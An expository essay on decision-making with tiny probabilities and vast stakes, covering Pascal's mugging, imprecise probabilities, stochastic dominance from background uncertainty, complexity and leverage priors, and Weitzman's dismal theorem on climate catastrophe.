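For example, suppose someone can bet on a hidden toss of a fair coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet's expected value is $2.50, so they want to take it. Someone has also drawn a hidden ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in completely unknown proportions. Before the person bets, an announcer will reveal whether the results match, counting heads with black and tails with yellow as matches. If they match, heads is as likely as black, which could have any probability from 0 to 1. If they don't, heads is as likely as yellow, with the same range. Either way, the worst case is now a loss of $10, so the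 person will refuse the bet. They would therefore pay up to $2.50 in advance to keep the announcer quiet. Maximality would permit them to refuse the bet after the announcement, but wouldn't require it.

### Where the range ends, and what to do inside it

The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. Pascal has no better evidence for an upper limit of one in 10¹⁶ than for one in 10¹⁹. Under the worst-case rule, he must give in to the threat of 10¹⁸ days of misery if he uses the first limit and refuse if he uses the second. Maximality's verdict also changes at the break-even point of one in 10¹⁸, but less drastically, since Pascal may do either with the first limit and must refuse with the second.

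There is also no accepted method for deriving the ends of the range from the evidence. One proposal is to include every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen reports a counterexample by the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which each coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin could have any bias, but the probability of either side should be exactly one half. The range can also have blurred edges, so that some probability assignments belong to it only to a degree. This is probably more realistic, but it doesn't provide a method for deciding how blurred they should be.

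Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that cluelessness is a real problem but would keep precise probabilities and ask how fragile they are. A person can be 50% sure both that a well-tested coin will land heads and that a new policy will help. A little new evidence should hardly change the first probability, but it could change the second a lot. Someone with a fragile probability can still act on it, and has a strong reason to investigate further if they can. This gives clearer advice than a range, but it brings back Pascal's original problem, because if his best guess is one in 10¹⁶, however fragile, the mugger's offer still has a positive expected value.

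Maximality avoids that result but gives very little guidance. It permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to hand it over, and Mogensen's donor may choose either charity. DiGiovanni accepts that impartial concern for consequences may not guide people at all, but says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can. Donors might also set aside the effects they are clueless about and judge projects by the rest, which would probably favour work with near-term benefits. That policy is sensible for anyone willing to leave some consequences out, but it isn't available to donors who chose speculative research for its effects on the distant future.

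Greaves doubts that the problem is as serious as it seems. Governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children also face serious arguments on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them. Most make a judgement and accept it, and Greaves suggests that excessive worry about charity might be as unhealthy as being unable to choose a career. If that is right, donors may use their own judgement to fund a project that is unlikely to succeed, but they cannot claim that expected value requires other donors to do the same.

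## The view that rationality permits several attitudes to long odds

The maximality rule that Mogensen discusses lets Pascal choose either way only because he doesn't know the odds. If he learned that the mugger had exactly a one in 10¹⁶ chance of delivering, he would have to maximise expected utility. Permissivists think two people can rationally choose differently between a safe bet and a long shot even when they agree about every probability and how good every outcome would be. In 2023 Tarsney recommended a view of this kind to people who find fanaticism hard to believe, and in 2026 he developed it under the name constrained permissivism.

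Suppose three donors can each either save five people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million, which is 10 lives in expectation. Ann's utility levels off after about a million lives, so she saves the five. Ben's utility has such a high limit that he acts like an expected-value maximiser, so he takes the long shot. Carla hasn't made up her mind and prefers neither. Constrained permissivism allows all three attitudes and forbids only the extremes. Complete fanatics can be money-pumped in the case of the blue and green coins, while people who always prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability end up with cyclic preferences.

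### Preference gaps and later choices

Carla has a preference gap, which is different from being indifferent. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but this person has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfillment. An extra dollar for the poet would settle the choice if they were indifferent, but it doesn't when they have a preference gap.

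In the same way, Carla prefers saving five people to saving four, but has no preference between the long shot and either. That seems to expose her to a loss. Suppose a charity offers to save five people on her behalf. If she declines, she must choose between saving four for certain and the long shot. Her preferences seem to let her decline the offer and then choose to save only four.

The fanatic's preferences require the choices that lead to a loss, while Carla's only allow them. Tarsney rules out those choices by treating preferences as a kind of intention. On this account, to prefer A to B is to intend not to choose B in any final choice where A is available, and a person with a preference gap between A and B has no such intention in either direction. Intentions can cover situations a person has never pictured. For example, an official who has resolved never to take bribes already intends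 to refuse an unexpected one.

Tarsney then adds a rule that a rational person must not intend any action that belongs only to stochastically dominated plans. Carla can save four people only if she first declines to save five, so any plan that saves the four is worse than saving the five. She must therefore either save the five or intend to refuse to save the four. If she declines to save the five and keeps her intentions, she now prefers the long shot to saving the four, so her first choice has settled part of what her preferences had left open.

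This solution makes Carla's options depend on her past. A newcomer who had never had the chance to save five people could rationally save the four, but Carla can't. Tarsney criticises resolute choice for giving past decisions too much authority. That criticism doesn't carry over to Carla, because her intention to refuse the four is her present preference, whereas a resolute fanatic must act against a present preference. She may still change her mind and end up worse off, but so may someone with complete preferences. Tarsney conjectures that the rule blocks every money pump against people with gaps in their preferences, but he has no proof.

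### How close one can come to the extremes

A second rule forbids any overall plan that is certain to produce a stochastically dominated prospect. With the blue and green coins, someone who takes the premium blue ticket must therefore be open to keeping at least one possible prize instead of swapping it for the green ticket. If they keep a prize of 657 years, they must also refuse to exchange it later for a slightly worse version of the green ticket, even though that version has infinite expected value.

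Rationality still permits nearly fanatical behaviour, because the limit on a person's utility can be as large as they like. A rational person may rank any finite list of prospects with finite expected values exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. Someone with gaps in their preferences can go a little further by intending to maximise expected value whenever the prospects have finite expectations, without deciding in advance where to stop when the expectations become infinite.

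Opponents of long shots have fewer options, because the circle of apparent improvements has finitely many steps and no rational person can prefer the sure improvement at every one. Someone with gaps in their preferences can prefer it at most of the steps and leave open which one they would refuse.

Constrained permissivism also permits choices that many people consider mad, such as trading a guaranteed utopia for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

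### How the background can make a long shot dominant

In practice, rationality may permit much less than this. Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a stochastically dominated option, and uncertainty about things the choice doesn't affect can make an option dominated. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explains this using Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. The long shot is worth 150 years in expectation, but he could reasonably choose either.

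In a variant of the case, a box generates a random number after Methuselah chooses and adds that many years to his total. Negative numbers stand for years of unhappy life. The number is drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and has a 50% chance of falling between −10,000 and 10,000. The safe bet no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years. It gives him a 50% chance of at least 100, while the long shot gives him about 50.2%. The long shot also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so it stochastically dominates the safe bet, and he has no reason to choose the safe bet.

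A sufficient condition for this result compares the long shot's advantages with its disadvantages. For each number of years x, let

D(x) = P(long shot alone gives at least x) − P(safe bet alone gives at least x)

Up to 100 years, D is 0.1 − 1, or −0.9, giving an area of 90. From 100 to 1,500 years, D is 0.1, giving an area of 140. The difference between the areas, 50 years, is the difference in expected value. The long shot is sure to dominate if the ratio of the areas, about 1.56, is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes within any span of 1,500 years. For Methuselah's box, that factor is only 1.16.

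If the background has heavy enough tails, stretching it brings this factor closer and closer to 1, so any option with a higher expected value eventually dominates. Suppose the three donors care about the total value in the world and are uncertain about that total by about a billion lives. The factor for their choice is then within a few per cent of 1, while the ratio of the areas is about 2, so Ann and Carla must join Ben in taking the long shot.

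Tarsney also proves that, against any given background, a long shot can be too improbable to dominate the safe bet, however large its prize. Suppose Methuselah's long shot offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of 150,000 years, which still has an expected value of 150. His chance of a total of at least 50 years is now 50.16% with the safe bet and 49.89% with the long shot, so neither dominates. Even an infinite prize would leave the long shot's figure at 49.89%.

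Another of Tarsney's examples shows how the requirement loosens. An agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving some number of people. The agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero.

| People saved if the gamble succeeds | p at which it has the higher expected value | p at which it dominates |
|---|---|---|
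| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the small prize, dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does, but for the large prize, it doesn't require taking the gamble until the probability is 12 times the threshold set by expected value.

### An approximate threshold

Suppose someone wants the world's total value to reach a certain target. A safe bet worth g makes the difference only if the value from everything else falls short of the target by no more than g, whereas a long shot with a vast prize makes the difference whenever it succeeds and there is any shortfall at all.

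Let R be the interquartile range of the background, which is the width of the middle half of its distribution. If the target is near the middle, the chance of falling short by less than g is about g/(2R), because a probability of one half is spread over a width of R. The chance that the background falls short and the long shot succeeds is about p/2. The long shot is therefore more likely to reach the target if

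p > g/R

Safe bets usually do best against long shots at targets near the middle. If the background's tails are heavy enough, a long shot that comfortably beats a safe bet at those targets will stochastically dominate it. This rule is approximate. For Methuselah, where g is 100 and R is 20,000, it gives a threshold of one in 200, while an exact calculation with a vast prize gives about one in 140.

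The next table applies the rule to a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a billion people.

| Lives saved by the safe bet | Interquartile range of the background | Approximate threshold | Does the long shot dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 lives | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 1 | 1 million lives | 1 in a million | Yes |
| 100 | 1 million lives | 1 in 10,000 | No |

Changing the prize from a billion lives to a trillion would leave every row the same. This is useful when the benefit is unknown, because a donor needs to know only that it would be much larger than R. Unlike Buffon's or Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities, this threshold depends on the size of the sure benefit and doesn't require anyone to treat a probability as zero. A person may still choose the long shot when its probability is below the threshold.

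But R is also a guess, and the verdict can depend on it. Tarsney thinks a billion lives is a conservative figure for someone who cares about all the value in the universe. If a life lasts 70 years, that is about 2.6 × 10¹³ days. Pascal's wallet is worth one day, so the threshold is about one in 26 trillion. His odds of one in 10¹⁶ are far below that, so he may keep the wallet. If he also counts past animals, whose numbers and welfare are much less certain, R could plausibly be a trillion lives. The threshold would then be one in 2.6 × 10¹⁶, and stochastic dominance would require him to hand over the wallet if the promised reward were large enough.

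Tarsney would treat such a result as a surprising discovery about what people should do, not as a refutation, because he thinks the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities. That is reasonable if the background has the required shape.

### What the tails must be like

Suppose the background is equally likely to be any whole number of lives from 1 to 1,000. Saving one more life guarantees a total of at least 2. The long shot will probably fail and could then leave a total of 1, so it can't dominate, however large its prize. For the long shot to dominate, the background must have no lower limit, and the probability of increasingly bad outcomes must not fall too quickly. Tarsney looks for tails that shrink no faster than an exponential curve, whereas a normal distribution's tails eventually shrink faster.

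Economists have found the same effect with money. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that whenever one gamble has a higher finite expected value than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. They construct this risk to suit the pair of gambles. To make accepting a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 dominate declining it, the risk can be drawn 99% of the time from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, but the other 1% must come from a distribution with heavier tails.

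Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that the background risk needn't be specially constructed. Anyone who prefers more money must accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 if the distribution of the rest of their wealth has exponential tails and a standard deviation of $200. A normal distribution gives the same result only if something, such as bankruptcy law, limits losses. Yet in one survey of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. People seem to judge such gambles in isolation, and may do the same when they dismiss long shots.

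Tarsney gives several reasons to expect heavy tails in the total value of the universe. With thinner tails, one would have to be extremely confident that the total was, say, −10²⁰ lives rather than −10²⁰ − 1, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish those hypotheses. Cosmologists also know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, apart from the possibility that it is infinite. And if someone gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, their overall distribution has heavy tails too. This last argument is hard to reject, but it doesn't show how wide the middle of the distribution is, only what shape the tails have.

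### Objections

Everything so far assumes precise probabilities. Suppose a foundation can say only that its chance of success is between one in a billion and one in a million, and the long shot dominates only if that chance is above one in 10 million. Dominance then holds for only part of the range, so under maximality the foundation may decline the long shot. The argument holds only if the long shot dominates for every combination of probability and background the evidence allows.

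The argument also needs value to add up across the universe. Someone who cares mainly about their own family has much less background uncertainty, and someone who cares about average welfare can't simply add the lives they save to those in distant galaxies. Tarsney replies that total value need only be one of the things a person cares about, because even if they give it little weight, their uncertainty about it would far exceed most ordinary stakes. His argument offers little guidance if the universe contains infinitely many lives, but expected value has at least as much trouble with that case.

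The background must be independent of the options as well as additive. Independence is doubtful if the same unknown facts affect both, as when how much fish can suffer affects both the background and the value of a project to help fish. People who follow Barrett in judging options by the difference they make will reject the argument altogether, because they leave the background out.

Some philosophers doubt that stochastic dominance applies to people with gaps in their preferences. In Francis and Gustafsson's example, one gamble makes a person a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other swaps the careers and adds a dollar either way. The second gamble is stochastically dominant, yet however the coin lands, the person won't prefer its result to the first gamble's. Francis and Gustafsson still think the second is the rational choice, because the gambles offer equal prospects of fulfilment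 and the second pays more on average. Tarsney largely avoids the problem by assuming that people can rank all outcomes and have gaps only between risky prospects. Donors who can't compare helping animals with helping people don't fit that assumption, so they need a defence like Francis and Gustafsson's.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects to the more radical theory in *Exceeding Expectations*, which requires only that rational agents avoid dominated options. Sempere finds it absurd to leave a choice undefined whenever neither option dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Without background uncertainty, the radical theory does permit someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, but very little background uncertainty is needed to rule that choice out. If the uncertainty has exponential tails, an interquartile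 range of 200 lives is enough.

The objection is harder to answer for extreme long shots. If a foundation's chance of success is well below g/R, neither dominance nor constrained permissivism settles whether it should fund the research. The foundation has to decide for itself and then stay consistent, so if it turns down a chance to save 100 people for the sake of the research, it can't later drop the research to save 90.

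## Whether the probability falls as fast as the promised benefit grows

If the probability of a benefit falls fast enough as the benefit grows, vast outcomes add little to the expected value, and a mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. An expected-value maximiser then does not need thresholds, ranges or limits on utility. So people who follow expected value and people who want to repair it disagree partly about how to choose and partly about how quickly the probability should fall.

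### Three rates of decline

Suppose a project is sure to save at least one life, and the chance that it saves more than v lives is v^(−a). This is a power law, and a larger a means a thinner tail. If we count only benefits up to some limit M and ignore the rest, the average is

a × (M^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)

or ln M, the natural logarithm of M, when a is exactly 1.

| | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
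| Chance of saving more than a million lives | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average, counting up to M = 10⁶ | 2.0 | 13.8 | 999 |
| Average, counting up to M = 10¹² | 2.0 | 27.6 | 999,999 |
| Average with no limit | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

When a is 2, benefits above a million lives add only two millionths of a life to the average, so raising the limit on the benefits we count beyond that point hardly matters. When a is 1, every tenfold band of benefits adds another 2.3 lives. When a is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it, and roughly two-thirds of the average comes from the highest band we include. In these last two cases, the average depends on the limit as well as the project.

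The benefits of real projects have limits. A vaccine can save at most the 8 billion people now alive, which gives an average of about 23 lives when a is 1. A project that might affect the whole future has a far higher limit. If that limit is 10⁸⁰ lives, roughly one for every atom within range of our telescopes, the average rises to only 184. But when a is 0.5, the same change raises the average from about 89,000 lives to 10⁴⁰.

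Past results rarely show which case applies. If a foundation measured the benefits of 100 similar projects and estimated a at 1, the standard error would be about 0.1. The average benefit is 11 lives if a is 1.1 and infinite if a is 0.9, and both values are about one standard error from the estimate. Karnofsky's normal prior avoids this problem only by assuming a thin tail.

### Averages that depend on the order of addition

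Projects can also do harm. Suppose a project is equally likely to help or to harm, and the size of either effect follows the power law with a = 1. If we count both up to the same limit, the average is zero. If we count benefits up to 10¹² lives and harms up to 10⁶, the project saves 6.9 lives on average. If we swap the limits, it causes 6.9 deaths on average. Without limits, the expectation is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

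Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, describe a coin game with a similar defect, which they call the Pasadena game. As in the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, but gains alternate with losses. Heads on the first toss wins $2, on the second loses $2, on the third wins $2.67, on the fourth loses $4, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … ≈ 0.69

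If we add the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain, the total is about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. The order in which we list the payoffs doesn't affect how good the game is, so the game has no expected value in the usual sense.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing such games by their "weak expectation", the amount that average winnings will probably be close to over many plays. For the Pasadena game, this is about 69 cents. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. A foundation making a one-off speculative grant is more like someone playing once than someone playing many times.

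### Complexity and de Blanc's theorem

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff developed a way to derive prior probabilities from complexity. It treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a prior of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down starts at about one in a million.

The complexity penalty is large enough to offset moderately extravagant promises. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a mugger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Pascal could reply that a full description of the mugger's magical world would take more than 332 bits, which would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Bostrom's mugger offered 10¹⁸ days, which 60 bits would offset. If the mugger offers a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), the same reply requires a description of about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but a far shorter program can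 produce a googolplex.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed how general the problem is in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). Imagine a machine that takes in a number and returns another number, which determines the user's utility. The user has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. They give some probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. De Blanc proved that if their utility function is computable, the expected utility of the new input converges to a finite value only if utility is bounded. The proof runs as follows:

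1. Number all possible programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input.
2. B(n) overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose some computable function F stayed above it. (Adding a constant takes care of any early exceptions.) One could then write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) would be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
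3. For each program that gives an output, construct a rule that fits every result so far and then returns a number whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large as that output. If utility is unbounded, a computer can find such a number by searching.
4. By assumption, the rules constructed from the first n programs each have a probability of at least 1/q(n), for some computable function q. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many rules have a probability times a utility of at least 1 in size.
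5. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't settle on a finite value.

A harsher penalty for complexity doesn't help, because the proof works for any rate of decline in probability that a computer can calculate, including 2⁻ⁿ and one divided by a googolplex to the power n.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit that a computer can find, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. Observation doesn't fix this, because any finite record is compatible with infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem, and ruling out other hypotheses only makes these more probable. Someone with such a prior therefore has no reason either to pay the mugger or to refuse, because the expected utility of both policies already includes every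 possible mugger, whether or not one is present.

The 2009 theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Every computable environment has some prior probability.
- The probabilities have a computable lower bound.
- Utility is unbounded, in a way that a computer can detect.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.

De Blanc thinks the last of these assumptions is perhaps the most questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family instead of the family itself. The theorem doesn't cover a donor who cares about lives they will never observe. But that donor's expected utility still isn't guaranteed to be finite, and de Blanc suggests that the argument might extend to other kinds of utility.

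De Blanc names three other ways out. One is an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a series of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Utility then has no limit but grows only as fast as complexity, so expected utility is finite, though it is hard to see why a donor would want such a function. Another is to exclude some computable environments, which requires a reason for choosing which ones. The simplest is to bound utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, an idealised agent with a complexity-based prior, to any continuous utility function. In that setting, only finitely many perceptions are possible at each step, so every continuous utility function is bounded and de Blanc's problem doesn't arise.

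### A penalty for importance

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a probability penalty that grows with the stakes. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only one of them can be the one deciding. Before looking at any evidence, each of us should therefore put the probability of being that person at only about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In his version, up to ten people can share the responsibility and each person's fate can depend on up to ten decisions, so the prior is at most 100/N, which is still inversely proportional to N.

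If the probability that a mugger will keep a promise falls in proportion to the number of lives promised, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If a promise to save a million people has a prior of one in a million, and a promise to save a googolplex has a prior of one in a googolplex, each is worth one life in expectation. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, proposes a similar prior because it limits how much anyone can lose to such offers.

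But the product of the probability and the benefit can be constant without being small. One expected life for five dollars is about 900 times as good as GiveWell's 2018 estimate of $4,500 per life for mosquito nets, so an expected-value maximiser should pay. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who bargains the mugger down to a penny for one five-hundredth of the lives. Since the smaller promise is 500 times as likely to be kept, the victim still gets one expected life.

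To refuse, Pascal needs a prior of c/N, where N is the number of lives promised and c is small enough to make the offer worthless. He can base c on the complexity of the mugger's claim. If magical powers take 40 bits to describe, c is about one in a trillion, and the expected number of lives saved is about one trillionth, whatever the mugger promises. If they take only ten bits, the offer is worth about as much as $4.39 spent on mosquito nets, just short of the asking price. Nobody knows the right number of bits, but a guess doesn't have to be revised each time the mugger raises the offer.

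Yudkowsky argues that both penalties are also needed to make the average finite. A hypothesis that takes K bits to state and puts N lives at stake has a prior of at most about 2^(−K)/N. Multiplying by N leaves 2^(−K), and these terms add up to no more than 1. De Blanc's theorem then doesn't apply, because the probabilities no longer have a computable lower bound. Calculating one would require knowing how large a benefit each program will produce, and no general method can even determine which programs will ever stop.

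Hanson's reasoning doesn't fit every mugging. Bostrom's mugger promises a vast number of days of life to Pascal himself, so there is no large group of other people to make Pascal's position improbable. One can repair the argument by counting days of life instead of people, since very few days can each decide the fate of 10¹⁸ others. The penalty should also cover bystanders, because standing next to someone who decides the fate of a googolplex of people is almost as rare as being that person. Otherwise bystanders, whose decisions affect nothing, could believe the mugger while Pascal, who heard exactly the same words, could not.

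### Whether evidence could overcome the penalty

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the mugger tears a hole in the sky and shows his victim the machinery that will save the googolplex of people, but the victim still refuses to believe him. To raise a prior of one in a googolplex to a substantial probability, a person needs evidence about a googolplex times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky's most generous estimate of what a human brain could take in over a century is a ratio of 10^(10²⁶), far below a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰). Long before the evidence became strong enough, it would be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the whole experience than that the mugger's claim was true.

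The same rule would damage science. A colleague of the victim discovers simple equations that fit all the astronomical data on dark energy. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, so everyone alive today could affect that many lives. The rule therefore makes the victim reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

Smaller stakes don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. It takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome that prior, and human eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. Looking around a room is therefore enough, as long as hardly anyone else in the history of the universe has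 the same experience. If future people ran 10²⁰ simulations of each early human life, seeing the room would be much weaker evidence of being one of the humans on whom the future depends.

For a foundation that hopes to protect 10 billion people, the leverage penalty is only about 33 bits. The foundation can easily gather that much information about its staff, its budget and the state of the science, but most of this information would be the same if the project were going to fail. To judge the project's chance of success, the foundation needs to know how often organisations with equally good evidence turn out to be mistaken, which the leverage penalty doesn't measure.

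Even when evidence can't make the claim believable, it changes what an expected-value maximiser should do. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if the mugger is lying. The probability that the mugger is honest rises from 1/N to about a billion/N, so the offer is now worth about a billion lives in expectation. The victim should hand over the five dollars despite being practically certain that the mugger is lying. How much the victim should give depends only on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky thinks this is better than ignoring the hole in the sky, but finds it suspiciously clever.

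Yudkowsky would rather refuse the mugger at first and, if the sky did open, conclude that his original prior had been a mistake. The mugger objects that anyone who would change their mind after such evidence must already give the claim more than an infinitesimal probability. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent but thinks this is acceptable for people who can't work out in advance everything their beliefs imply. He offered the combined penalty as his best current idea and described the problem as wide open.

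*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends being nearly certain that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Given Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, it considers this the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet. It concedes that falling credences would still permit some long shots and that evidence might overturn the prior. The defence also does not address fanaticism itself, because the devil's tickets come with stated probabilities, and a person who disbelieves every real mugger must still decide whether to trade if those odds are genuine.

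### The dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change met the same problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in about two centuries. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, so the answer depends heavily on how likely our descendants are to be desperately poor.

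Suppose consumption falls to e^(−y) of its present level. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, an extra unit is then worth e^(2y) times as much as it is today, or 10,000 times as much after a 99% fall. If y followed a normal distribution whose spread economists knew, the probability of large values of y would shrink faster than e^(2y) grows, so the average value of an extra unit would be finite.

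But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks like y^(−(n+k)), where k represents prior knowledge. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. If n + k is 10, for example, the product of e^(2y) and y⁻¹⁰ is about 0.002 when y is 5, 0.05 when y is 10 and 23,000 when y is 20. The average is therefore infinite. More data make the product start rising later, but no finite amount prevents it.

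When y is 20, consumption is about two billionths of its present level, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" is that the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as λ does. With the same risk aversion, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability p of destruction is

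pλ / (1 + pλ)

| λ | Share worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Estimates of the value of an individual life suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilisation should be much higher but doesn't know how much. λ has the same role as M in the power-law table. A cut-off removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on a number nobody understands well. Weitzman also rejects treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, because that discards what may be the most important part of the analysis.

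Weitzman doesn't conclude that every imaginable disaster deserves unlimited spending. n + k is high for asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past impacts, but it is low for the climate because nobody has seen greenhouse gases rise so far so quickly. His very rough guess, based on 22 studies and an allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, was a 5% chance that doubling these gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming.

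### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), which distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose planners must decide how far from a fault line people may build. They first consider earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. Tail dominance is weak if the recommended distance changes a lot but eventually settles, so that rare earthquakes matter but the planners can still find an answer. If the distance keeps growing, tail dominance is strong and no best policy exists.

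Strong dominance requires both a heavy tail and utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks the second condition is unrealistic, because a society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). This is fanaticism about losses, and Nordhaus would avoid it by treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's minimum consumption level already has that effect, so on this point they differ mainly over whether anyone can choose the minimum with confidence.

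Nordhaus also looked for evidence about the tails. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show a close relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship exaggerates the warming that carbon dioxide causes, so Nordhaus uses it to set an upper limit of around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. For the economic tail, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The severe falls followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, but for falls of more than 70% the exponent was about 2.4. He calculated that an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if risk aversion were at least 4, twice the value Weitzman regards as plausible.

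These data are a real check on the theorem, but they are weakest for the worst falls, which matter most. The estimate for those falls has a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Countries in crisis can also trade with others and receive aid, which would be much harder if every country collapsed at once. An upper limit on warming doesn't set a limit on the damage. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman points out that many formulas fit the expected damage from small temperature rises equally well but give enormously different results for large ones. He adds that Nordhaus, by objecting to a utility function he uses in his own models, confirms that the results depend on the function chosen.

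Nordhaus's most useful point for a funder is that the dismal theorem does not model policies. If most of the expected loss from asteroids comes from objects too large for any spending to deflect, those objects make no difference to the choice between a large asteroid-defence programme and a small one, however heavy the tail. A funder therefore needs to estimate how much of the tail its money could remove.

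## How much the answer moves when the invented numbers move

Funders usually estimate expected value by multiplying guesses, such as the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that anyone uses it in time, and the number of people it would protect. If one guess is ten times too high, so is the product. The expected value also depends on how unsure the funder is about each guess, and it can rise enormously as that uncertainty grows.

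### Why a wider range has a higher average

Suppose a foundation's best guess is that a project will save 1,000 lives, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, with equal probability. Ten times higher would mean 9,000 more lives saved than the guess, while ten times lower would mean only 900 fewer, so the average is above 1,000.

The usual model for such a guess is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The best guess is the median, and

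Mean = median × e^(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Most people find it easier to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. Each factor of ten in that range adds about 0.7 to s.

| Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom | Mean divided by median | Chance that the truth is above the mean | Top share of cases that supplies half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
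| 1,000 | 9 | 15% | 1 in 56 |
| 1 million | 6,800 | 1.8% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1 billion | 400 million | 0.08% | 1 in 6.7 billion |

In the last row, a best guess of 1,000 lives becomes an expected 400 billion, about 50 times the number of people alive. A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so the foundation has to add one wherever a real limit exists. Probabilities, for example, can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best guess at a project's chance of success is one in a million, with a 90% range from one in a billion to one in 1,000. The formula gives a mean of about one in 150, but four-fifths of that comes from probabilities above 100%. Counting those as 100% lowers the mean to about one in 580, which is still 1,700 times the best guess.

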